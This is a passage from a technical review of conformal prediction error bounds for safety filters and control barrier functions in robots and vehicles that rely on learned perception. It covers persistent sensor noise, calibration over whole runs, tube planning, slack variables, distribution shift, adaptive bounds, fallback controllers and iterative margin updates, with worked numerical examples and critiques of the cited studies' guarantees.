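*Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2025) has the same gap between one step and a whole run. It covers machines with a finite set of states and actions, such as a simplified model of an aircraft on a taxiway. Conformal prediction gives a set of possible states, and a "shield" allows an action only if it is safe for all of them. This makes each step safe with a chosen probability, but the paper's result on the probability of ever reaching an unsafe state assumes perfect perception.

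### What persistent noise does to the product

The proof by Yang and colleagues assumes that the error bound holds with probability 1 − α at each update, whatever happened before, so it multiplies the probabilities. New independent noise at every update satisfies this assumption, but a raindrop that stays on the sensor does not. Suppose each disturbance lasts for a fixed time before a new one replaces it, and the error depends only on the disturbance. The chance that all errors in a 30-second run stay within a 75% bound is then as follows.

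| Duration of each disturbance | Separate disturbances per run | Chance that every error is within the bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0.007 s | about 4,200 | practically 0 |
| 1 s | 30 | 0.02% |
| 10 s | 3 | 42% |
| 30 s | 1 | 75% |

So persistence can make the bound much more likely to hold throughout the run, but it also makes each violation more dangerous. With independent errors, the car would hit a wall 0.35 m away only if its estimates erred badly in the same direction for most of about 50 updates. With a persistent disturbance, a single unlucky draw is enough. If the simulation used new noise for every scan, as Yang and colleagues' model suggests, its 93% may be too optimistic for a sensor with lasting faults.

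Adding the failure probabilities instead of multiplying the success probabilities avoids assuming that failures are independent, and it lowers the guarantee only slightly when α is small. With α = 0.000017 and 4,200 updates, the guarantee falls from 93.1% to 92.9%. However, each update's bound must still hold at the car's actual state. A lasting disturbance can violate that requirement by steering the car to where its effect on the estimate is worst.

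### One score per run

Jahanshahi and Chen solve both problems by calibrating on the largest error of each run. The errors within a run can then depend on each other and on the path in any way, but the calibration runs must use the same controller as the future run.

Using one score per run takes much less data than the simple method, which gets a 95% guarantee over several steps by dividing the allowed 5% failure probability among them. *Conformal Methods for Quantifying Uncertainty in Spatiotemporal Data* (2022) calculates that the simple method requires the 99% quantile of the errors at each step for 5 steps and the 99.75% quantile for 20 steps, which often makes the bounds too large to be useful. For the 251 sampling times in Jahanshahi and Chen's example, the simple method would need over 5,000 runs to give any finite bound, while one score per run needs only 19. The difference in the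 size of the bounds also depends on how often very large errors occur. In *Conformal Prediction Regions for Time Series using Linear Complementarity Programming* (2023), scoring whole sequences reduced the bounds more in the case study whose errors seemed to have the longer tail.

Jahanshahi and Chen simulated a machine that avoids round obstacles for 5 seconds, using noisy measurements of its position. With 500 runs and α = 0.05, the bound was the 476th smallest of the runs' maximum errors, 0.0742. They enlarged the obstacles by this bound plus a small allowance for error growth between samples. The observed share of safe runs exceeded the guaranteed 95%.

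Their allowance for error growth seems too small. They assume the error changes by at most 0.0146 per second. But the observer corrects its position estimate at a rate of twice the difference between measured and estimated position, so measurement noise of 0.1 can change the error by 0.2 per second. A bound derived from their stated noise limits would increase the radius to about 0.084 within each 0.02-second interval, instead of 0.0745. Increasing the radius this way is a modest change in this example and does not affect the conformal part of the argument.

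Changing a controller's margin changes how it drives the machine, which can change the estimation errors and so the margin it needs. Jahanshahi and Chen therefore repeat the calibration until the radius stabilises. In their example, which uses a simple observer with a fixed gain and no learned part, repeating it made no difference because the control input cancels out of the error equation. The error of a network that reads camera images depends on where the machine goes, so the repetition matters for such a network, and the radius may not stabilise.

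Suppose a small margin lets a car take a shortcut past a glass door, where the estimator's error is 0.40 m. Recalibration then raises the margin to 0.40 m, so the car has to take another route. The errors there are 0.02 m, so the next calibration lowers the margin to 0.02 m and the car returns to the door. Engineers can break the cycle by keeping the larger margin. A margin is large enough if new runs driven with it produce an error bound no larger than the margin.

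A single radius also has to cover the worst moment of the run, so it is larger than necessary at other times. *Conformalized Kalman Filters for State Estimation with Trustworthy Confidence Regions* (Weisman, Shlezinger and Laufer-Goldshtein, 2026) reduces this excess by calibrating the uncertainty that a Kalman filter calculates for its own estimates. It proves guarantees both for single moments and for whole runs. For example, a filter's error might be 2 cm on an ordinary stretch and 40 cm at the glass door. If the filter calculates standard deviations of 1 cm and 20 cm for these places, a margin of two standard deviations covers the error in both. If it calculates 1 cm at the door too, the margin has to be 40 standard deviations, which is again 40 cm everywhere.

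Even calibration on whole runs would probably not give the corridor car a usable guarantee, because the bound would have to cover the largest error in a run. Suppose a run has 4,200 independent errors and 75% of them are below 0.32 m. The largest would be around 1 m if the errors in a single coordinate were Gaussian, and around 2 m if the error sizes were exponential. Both exceed 0.75 m, the error at which the corridor has no room left. The car needs smaller errors, for example from an observer that averages successive scans. Yang and colleagues plan to add past observations to their perception map.

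### Planning sets of reachable states

A barrier function reacts to each estimate separately. *VISION-SLS* (Leeman, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) instead plans a path together with the rule for correcting deviations from it. For every step, it calculates the set of all states the machine could reach under the assumed disturbances. These sets form a tube around the path, and the whole tube has to stay clear of obstacles.

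A sideways-moving car shows why it helps to choose the correction rule in advance. Suppose each estimate may be wrong by up to 0.35 m, the car may drift by up to 0.01 m per step, and at each step the controller removes a fraction K of the estimated deviation. If the car starts exactly on its path, the largest possible deviation after n steps is

(0.35K + 0.01) × (1 − (1 − K)^n)/K.

| Fraction K | After 10 steps | After 100 steps |
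|---|---|---|
| 0 (ignores the sensor) | 0.10 m | 1.00 m |
| 0.05 | 0.22 m | 0.55 m |
| 0.5 | 0.37 m | 0.37 m |

Ignoring such a poor sensor is safest for a short manoeuvre, but the sensor is necessary over a longer distance. VISION-SLS chooses a separate correction for each pair of a measurement and a later input. Because the error bound can vary with the state, the planner can also route the machine through places where the camera works better.

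For images, a large pretrained network extracts features, and a smaller trained network reduces them to a few numbers that depend almost linearly on the state. Leeman and colleagues then fit a polynomial that lies above most of the remaining errors. In a simulated car park with an overhead camera, this bound covered 91.4% of test states after calibration with 50 points and 99% with 500. Using 1,500 points did not improve it.

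In that car park, the controller planned with the error bound violated a constraint in 1.6% of 750 runs, compared with 6.5% for a controller planned as if the estimates were exact. With a simulated quadrotor, planning with the error bound made the tube narrower but did not reduce violations, because neither controller violated any constraint.

Leeman and colleagues' method was safe in 100% of runs on Yang and colleagues' corridor task, compared with the 93% Yang and colleagues reported. Leeman and colleagues do not say how many runs they did. They attribute the result to "hard guarantees on safety" given a valid error bound, but exponential noise has no upper limit, so a bound fitted to a finite sample is not certain to cover every reading. Their implementation also omits the error from approximating the motion with linear equations, which the proof includes. The results are therefore evidence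 that the method works well in these tasks, but they do not show that the guarantee applies to the controllers tested.

In a hardware test, a small wheeled robot crossed an office using its own camera. A constant error bound covered 99.8% of the errors, and all three runs stayed within the planned tube. With only three runs, the true failure rate could still be as high as 63% at 95% confidence. Planning a 12-second path took about 6 seconds, so this controller is better suited to known surroundings than to sudden obstacles.

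One can also calibrate the tube itself. *Statistical Contraction for Chance-Constrained Trajectory Optimization of Non-Gaussian Stochastic Systems* (D'Silva and Tsukamoto, 2026) applies the conformal rule to a score that limits how far the machine strays from its planned path. In simulations of a car, the highest failure rate at any time step was 0% or 1.5%, depending on the noise, compared with 10% or 20.5% for a method that assumed Gaussian noise. A small drone stayed within its calculated region in all 15 flights. These tests involved no learned estimator, because the controller received the state directly in simulation and from motion-capture cameras in flight. The guarantee also applies to each time step separately, so a permitted failure rate of 10% per step gives no useful bound on the chance of a failure during a run of 200 steps.

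### When no input satisfies the constraints

If the error bound in the corridor is 0.8 m, the left wall requires u ≥ κ(0.8 − x̂) and the right wall requires u ≤ κ(0.7 − x̂), so no velocity satisfies both. With a smaller bound, limits on the car's velocity can still make the constraints impossible to meet. For example, with a bound of 0.35 m, κ = 4 per second and an estimate of 0.05 m, the car would have to move right at 1.2 m/s, but its maximum is 1 m/s. Other traffic can have the same effect. *Risk-Bounded Control with Kalman Filtering and Stochastic Barrier Functions* (2021) gives the example of a driver who swerves into the lane of an autonomous car.

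The usual remedy is to add a slack variable s, which relaxes the condition to c ≥ margin − s, and to penalise s in the optimisation problem. The solver then always finds an input, and a large penalty keeps that input close to the least unsafe one. In the corridor with a bound of 0.8 m and κ = 1, the smallest sufficient slack is 0.05 m/s. With this slack, the conditions are the same as for a bound of 0.75 m, so the controller no longer protects against errors between 0.75 and 0.8 m.

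Jahanshahi and Chen state that a positive slack removes their safety guarantee. Dean and colleagues note that a weaker form of safety can remain if the slack stays small. In *Chance Constraint Robust Control with Control Barrier Functions* (2020), the problem without slack has no solution when the noise has constant covariance. The controller with slack variables behaved well in simulation, but its constraints no longer hold with the intended probability.

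The form of the penalty also affects whether the filter meets the limit exactly. Dean and colleagues add ps² to half the squared change in the input, where s is the slack. If the proposed velocity exceeds the limit by v, the sum is smallest at s = v/(1 + 2p), which is never zero. With p = 100 and v = 1 m/s, the filter exceeds the limit by about 0.005 m/s even when it could have met it. A penalty proportional to s, with a large enough factor, keeps the slack at zero whenever the problem without slack has a solution.

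Designers should check for infeasibility before the machine moves. Jahanshahi and Chen calculate beforehand the set of estimated states from which the machine can stay safe within its input limits, and inside that set a permitted input normally exists. The calculation uses a grid over all state variables, so it quickly becomes impractical as their number grows. During operation, the controller should record every positive slack, because the full guarantee does not hold while slack is positive. In an empty corridor, a car that can stop at once can use stopping as a safe fallback, but a Segway cannot, because it has to keep moving to stay upright.

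## What to do when sensor conditions leave the calibrated range

A conformal error bound is based on how the sensor behaved during calibration. If it later starts to rain, the errors grow but the bound stays the same, so the controller's margin is too small. Engineers can respond in several ways, but each requires some knowledge of the new conditions.

### How much coverage a shift can cost

The total variation distance between two probability distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same event. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they do not overlap at all. Let d be this distance between the errors during calibration and the errors in use. A bound calibrated for a coverage of 1 − α then covers a new error with a probability of at least

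1 − α − d.

*Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium* (2026) gives a short proof. Under the calibration conditions, the error is within the bound with probability at least 1 − α. By the definition of d, the shift can lower the probability of any event by at most d, so after the shift the error is still within the bound with probability at least 1 − α − d.

With α = 0.05 and d = 0.03, the guarantee falls from 95% to 92%. Calibrating at α = 0.02 restores it, since 98% minus 3% is 95%, but a finite bound then needs at least 49 calibration errors instead of 19. With d = 0.10, no finite quantile can guarantee 95%, because even a bound that covered every error under the old conditions would guarantee only 90% under the new ones.

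The formula gives the worst-case coverage. In the earlier example, where Gaussian errors double in size, d is 0.32, so the formula guarantees at least 63% coverage for a 95% bound. The actual coverage is 67%, which is close to the guarantee, but *A comparative study of conformal prediction methods for valid uncertainty quantification* (2024) compared guaranteed and actual coverage in simulations and found the guarantee too weak in general.

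The distance also ignores how far the errors have moved. In the Gaussian example, doubling the bound would restore exactly 95%, but the formula cannot show this. If every error rose from 2.0 cm to 2.1 cm, d would be 1 and the formula would guarantee nothing, although widening the bound by one millimetre would be enough.

### Why the distance is hard to know

Calculating d requires the error distribution under the new conditions. *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) calls it impractical to estimate d without the two probability densities. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, the largest change in the share of errors below any one threshold, is somewhat easier to estimate. It is never larger than d, and *On a Probability Inequality for Order Statistics* (2026) shows that it also limits the loss of coverage. But measuring it requires true errors from the new conditions,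 and an engineer with enough of those could simply recalibrate.

Comparing the raw readings avoids the need for true states, but it can greatly overstate the problem. As *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains, the distance between two sets of scores is at most the distance between the data behind them, and can be much smaller. If a camera pixel that never showed pure white fails and then always shows it, the distance between old and new images is 1. But the estimator may hardly use that pixel, so its errors may not change.

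The distance also tends to be larger for whole runs than for single readings, because small differences add up. *Sketched Calibration for Conformal Prediction under Covariate Shift* (2026) uses an upper limit that grows with the square root of the number of independent draws. Suppose an estimator has Gaussian errors of 2 cm, and dirt on the sensor adds an offset of 1.5 mm. The distance is 0.03 for one reading, 0.29 for 100 independent readings, and over 0.98 for the 4,200 updates in a 30-second run of the corridor car.

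Using only the largest error of each run reduces this growth. In the same example, the distance for the largest error in the direction of the offset is about 0.10, which is still too large for any finite quantile to guarantee 95%, even though the offset is tiny.

### What each response has to know

| Response | What engineers must know | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Enlarge the bound in advance | A limit on the shift | The real shift exceeds the limit |
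| Correct the bound from observed errors | The true state, soon after each estimate | The correction comes too late |
| Scale the margin by an uncertainty score | A score that rises when the error does | The score stays low, or rises so much that the machine stops |
| Switch to a fallback controller | When the estimates fail, and a safe place the machine can reach without them | The alarm comes late, or the remaining sensors fail too |

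Enlarging the bound is the simplest option. Engineers can measure the change in sensor conditions with total variation or another f-divergence, but they still have to choose how large a change to allow for. They might base that limit on earlier recordings for familiar changes, such as an ageing sensor, though they have to guess for a fault nobody has seen before.

*Conformal Signal Temporal Logic for Robust Reinforcement Learning Control* (Beirami and Islam, 2026) tests a conformal error bound outside the conditions in which it was calibrated. A learned controller sets the throttle of a simulated F-16, and a filter checks whether the predicted airspeed, allowing for the error bound, stays within a required range. Beirami and Islam calibrated the bound under normal conditions, then added measurement noise, delays and a change in the aircraft's aerodynamics. In the hardest case, the aircraft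 met the requirement in 19 of 20 runs with this filter, 15 with a simple limit on throttle changes and 12 with no filter.

Beirami and Islam's theory guarantees nothing in the hardest case, because they treat enlarging the bound as optional and give no limit on the distribution shift. They nonetheless describe the result as a strong probabilistic guarantee under such shift. The 19 successes in 20 runs are encouraging evidence about these particular disturbances, but with so few runs the true success rate could be as low as 75%.

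### Correcting the bound from observed errors

Adaptive conformal prediction needs no limit on the shift. It changes the quantile after every step, according to whether the last error was within the bound:

new α = old α + η × (target α − miss).

The variable miss is 1 if the error exceeded the bound and 0 otherwise, and η is a learning rate. With a target miss rate of 0.05 and η = 0.05, a miss lowers α by 0.0475, which enlarges the bound, and a hit raises α by 0.0025.

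Zhou, Zhang and Luo (2024), in *Safety-Critical Control with Uncertainty Quantification using Adaptive Conformal Prediction*, combine this rule with control barrier functions. They study random disturbances of a robot's motion, where the robot can compare its predicted position with the one it reaches. An estimator's error is harder to observe because the estimate is usually the best information available. A car would need an occasional independent position measurement, for example from a marker at a known location, and could update the bound only when it had one.

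The guarantee applies to average coverage over time. Over H steps, this average falls short of the target by at most (α₀ + η)/(ηH), where α₀ is the starting value of α. With the numbers above, the limit is 2/H, or one percentage point after 200 steps. The misses can still cluster where they do the most harm, so a car could average 95% coverage and still have a wrong bound at every glass door.

The learning rate η is hard to choose. With η = 0.05, two misses in a row push α below zero, and the bound is then infinite for the next 19 readings. No input is safe for every possible state, so the controller must stop, use slack or cap the bound, and capping it invalidates the coverage guarantee. With η = 0.005, α stays positive for ten misses in a row. At ten readings per second, that is one second of bad estimates, longer than the 0.3 seconds the car in the earlier braking example took to hit the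 wall.

### Scaling the margin by an uncertainty score

ATOM-CBF, the method of Yun and Azizan, needs neither a limit on the shift nor new true states. It computes an uncertainty score for each reading and enlarges the margin in proportion. They released it in 2025 and published it in June 2026. It works in four steps:

1. Collect calibration readings with known states from the same conditions as the training data, and compute the uncertainty score of each.
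2. Discard readings whose score is more than one standard deviation from the mean.
3. For each part of the state, find the largest ratio of error to score among the remaining readings.
4. In use, multiply these ratios by the score of the current reading, combine the results into one number, and use it as the error bound in the barrier condition.

For example, a calibration reading with an error of 0.1 m and a score of 4 has an error-to-score ratio of 0.025. If that is the largest ratio and a new reading has a score of 10, the error bound for the distance is 0.25 m.

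Yun and Azizan tested two scores, one from a deep ensemble and one from SCOD. The ensemble has five networks trained from different random starting weights, and its score is the variance of their outputs. SCOD uses only one network and stores a summary of how sensitive that network's training loss is to changes in the weights. It then gives a high score to inputs that do not fit this summary.

The first test simulated a one-tenth-scale racing car (F1Tenth) with a 1,080-ray LiDAR. The car's network was trained to locate small round obstacles, but the obstacles in this test were large squares, triangles and stars. Each column covers 1,000 runs.

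| | Plain safety filter | ATOM-CBF with SCOD | ATOM-CBF with deep ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reached the goal | 63.6% | 96.1% | 33.7% |
| Got stuck | 18.4% | 3.9% | 66.3% |
| Collided | 18.0% | 0% | 0% |
| Distance error within its bound | not applicable | 20.6% | 70.3% |
| Direction error within its bound | not applicable | 54.4% | 99.99% |

The SCOD and ensemble versions both prevented all collisions, and with SCOD the car also reached its goal more often than with the plain filter. The ensemble was slightly better at telling unfamiliar readings from familiar ones, but it left the car stuck in two thirds of the runs. A score can identify unfamiliar readings as long as it is higher for them than for familiar ones, but it must also be the right size to set a safety margin.

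With the published settings, the average margin on calibration data was about 0.18 for SCOD and 0.20 for the ensemble, in a mixture of metres and radians. On the new obstacles, SCOD's scores rose about 2.5-fold, which gives a margin of 0.44. The ensemble's scores often rose tenfold or more, which gives a margin of at least 2.0. For a stationary car, the barrier condition requires the heading to clear the obstacle's edge by an angle equal to the margin in radians. This angle is about 25° with SCOD and 115° with the ensemble, so a car using the ensemble has to point well away from an obstacle in front of it.

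The last two rows of the table count time steps. In the successful SCOD version, the true distance error was within its bound only 21% of the time, so the absence of collisions does not show that the bound was valid. Yun and Azizan say that high coverage was not their goal, and they describe their safety assurances as empirical. The safety theorem behind the barrier condition requires a valid bound, so it does not explain these results.

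Several features of the test may have helped. The filter was given the true radius of the circle around each obstacle, even for unfamiliar shapes. It also kept the car from pointing at an obstacle, however far away, which left time to correct errors. Errors in the safe direction do no harm, but they still count as misses when they exceed the bound.

The method's second step removed 15% of the 40,000 calibration readings, including some with a very low score and a noticeable error. When Yun and Azizan kept those readings, the largest distance ratio more than doubled and the share of runs that reached the goal fell from 96% to 28%. Discarding them is useful in practice, but the low-scoring ones have errors that the score does not reveal, which the method must rule out.

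The second test used the four-legged robot from the first section. In the pale scene with the cube, the plain filter allowed collisions in 97 of 100 trials, while both versions of ATOM-CBF prevented every collision. This test could not reveal excessive caution, because the robot had no goal to reach and its ordinary controller steered it towards the obstacle, so a robot that stayed still would also have passed.

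The tests changed the obstacles and the lighting but added no random sensor noise. An uncertainty score cannot detect every kind of noise. As the section on training explained, if noise lengthens one range in the corridor and shortens the other by the same amount, the result matches a clean reading from another position. A score computed from that reading alone does not rise, even though the estimate is wrong.

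### Switching to a fallback controller

If the estimates become too poor, the machine can stop using them. This is safe only if it can manage without them, so it has to prepare while the estimates are still good. *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone, 2023) presents a planner that does this. At every step, it computes a normal plan and a fallback plan that uses only simpler sensors, such as a speed sensor. The fallback plan must end in a recovery set, a set of states in which the machine can stay safe without the learned estimator. Both plans start with the same input, so if an alarm sounds one step later, the machine can still follow the rest of the fallback plan.

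In one simulation, a drone had to cross a busy road. Its recovery set was the ground on either side of the road, where it could land. The planner slowed the drone before the road until the planner found a fallback plan that reached the far side. A simpler planner, which looked for a way to reach safe ground only after the vision system had failed, landed the drone on the road.

The alarm uses an anomaly score. Engineers record runs in the expected bad conditions and note the score at the moment when the estimation error first exceeds its bound. A conformal rule then sets the alarm threshold. If n recorded runs contain such a failure, the machine stays safe with a probability of at least

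1 − δ − 1/(n + 1) − d,

where δ is the chosen rate of missed failures and d is the total variation distance between the recorded failures and those in use. Sinha and colleagues show that d is zero if the mix of conditions stays the same and engineers record the runs with the same planner, using the true state to trigger the fallback.

One test of the method used a simulated aircraft taxiing down a runway. The network was trained on 40,000 images, all taken on clear mornings, but in the test rain or snow could start during a run. When the alarm went off, the aircraft braked to a stop as its fallback. The alarm was calibrated on 100 runs, and in 900 test runs the rate of missed failures stayed within its guaranteed limit at every setting. With a permitted failure rate of 10%, no aircraft left the runway. In over 80% of the runs that the alarm interrupted, the aircraft would otherwise have failed.

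This is strong evidence that an alarm needs much less data from bad conditions than a new perception network would. But the alarm's calibration runs included rain, so the rain was new only to the network. If a disturbance is missing from those runs, d is unknown again. The method also relies on the simpler sensors staying accurate. It does not switch back, so a few seconds of glare would stop the aircraft for the rest of the run.

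An alarm that needs many readings may come too late. The adaptive filter in the earlier example needed a few dozen readings to distinguish a noisier sensor from more erratic motion. Thirty readings take three seconds at ten per second. A car moving sideways at 0.2 m/s covers 0.6 m in that time, which is 40% of the corridor's width.

### When the controller causes the shift

Errors can change even if the sensor and the weather stay the same, because the controller determines which states the machine visits. In the previous section, a smaller margin led a car past a glass door, where its estimator was much less accurate. A larger margin also changes the controller, so it may not be safer.

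*Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which adding a calibrated margin makes a safe controller unsafe. A machine must stay to the right of a boundary. Its model predicts that a positive input moves it right, but a positive input actually moves it left. During calibration, a simple controller always applies a small negative input, so the machine moves right and stays safe in every run. The engineer calculates a margin from the model's error in those runs. To keep this margin, the new controller applies a large positive input, which moves the machine left across the boundary in every run.

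This example is extreme because the model is wrong about the direction of motion. It also concerns errors in the motion model, with the state known exactly. But the same problem can arise with perception errors, since they also depend on where the controller takes the machine.

### Updating the margin in rounds

Jahanshahi and Chen's remedy was to recalibrate with each new controller. *Who Moved My Distribution?* (2025) treats this as a repeated calculation in which a distribution of runs determines an error bound, the bound determines a controller, and the controller produces the next distribution. Under smoothness assumptions, the process converges to a distribution that reproduces itself. The bound then fits the controller that uses it, but earlier controllers may have had bounds that were too small.

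Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*, protect each round as well. They assume that changing the margin by one metre changes the score of any run, which is its largest error, by at most κ metres. If r is the current margin and q is the conformal bound from runs with that margin, the next margin r′ must satisfy

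r′ ≥ q + κ|r′ − r|.

The last term allows for errors that changing the margin may itself add. With r = 0.40 m, q = 0.10 m and κ = 0.3, the smallest solution is 0.17 m, whereas simple recalibration would set the margin to 0.10 m immediately. If new runs again give q = 0.10 m, the next margin is 0.12 m, so the margin shrinks gradually.

The scheme guarantees the chosen coverage in each round, with high confidence over the choice of calibration runs. The formula for the next margin requires κ < 1, but the proof of convergence requires κ < 1/3, because the margin can otherwise move further from its final value each round. The 2025 version must also start with a margin known to be safe, which in practice means a very large one.

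In a simulation of a car and a pedestrian who reacts to it, the scheme reduced the margin to about 0.78 and kept coverage at the 90% target. A bound from a single calibration had almost no coverage. Simple recalibration also had almost none in the first rounds and recovered only once the margin had settled. In a second simulation, with six small drones, κ was 0.6, which is outside the range the proof covers, but the process still converged and the margin fell from 8 m to about 1 m.

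The 2026 study applies the same idea to barrier functions and errors in the motion model. In a maze with 17 obstacles and a target coverage of 90%, actual coverage was 66.8% for a single calibration, 87.2% for simple recalibration and 99.8% for the new scheme. All three methods used the 198th smallest of 200 calibration scores, which would cover 98.5% of new runs on average if nothing changed. The shift lowered coverage by about 32 percentage points for the single calibration and 11 for simple recalibration. All three methods still kept the machine safe in every run, so here too an invalid bound did not lead to collisions.

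The per-round guarantee also weakens over many rounds. In the maze, each round had a 5% chance of an unlucky calibration set. Over 20 rounds these chances can add up to 100%, so the proof does not rule out an invalid margin in at least one of them. The theoretical value of κ grows exponentially with the length of a run, so Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues allow engineers to estimate it from data instead, which somewhat lowers the confidence level of the guarantee.

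Two other methods also limit what an update can do. *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) similarly limits how much the scores can change, for teams of machines that share a task. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) restricts the update itself by capping how much more likely the new controller may make any outcome than the old one did. If the cap is a factor of two, a bound that fails in 2.5% of the old runs fails in at most 5% of the new ones. Engineers then choose the size of the shift instead of estimating it.

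The two schemes of Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues address motion models and the behaviour of other agents, but engineers could apply them to perception by using the largest estimation error of each run as the score. Every round would need new runs with known true states, and these experiments used 200 to 1,000 per round. The schemes also need a limit on κ, but no κ below 1 is valid in the glass door example, because a tiny change of margin can switch the car to another route and raise its largest error from 0.02 to 0.40 m. Planning the route separately and keeping it fixed while the margin changes would remove that jump. Even then, κ accounts only for changes that the controller causes, so the new margin may still be too small if it starts to rain between two rounds.
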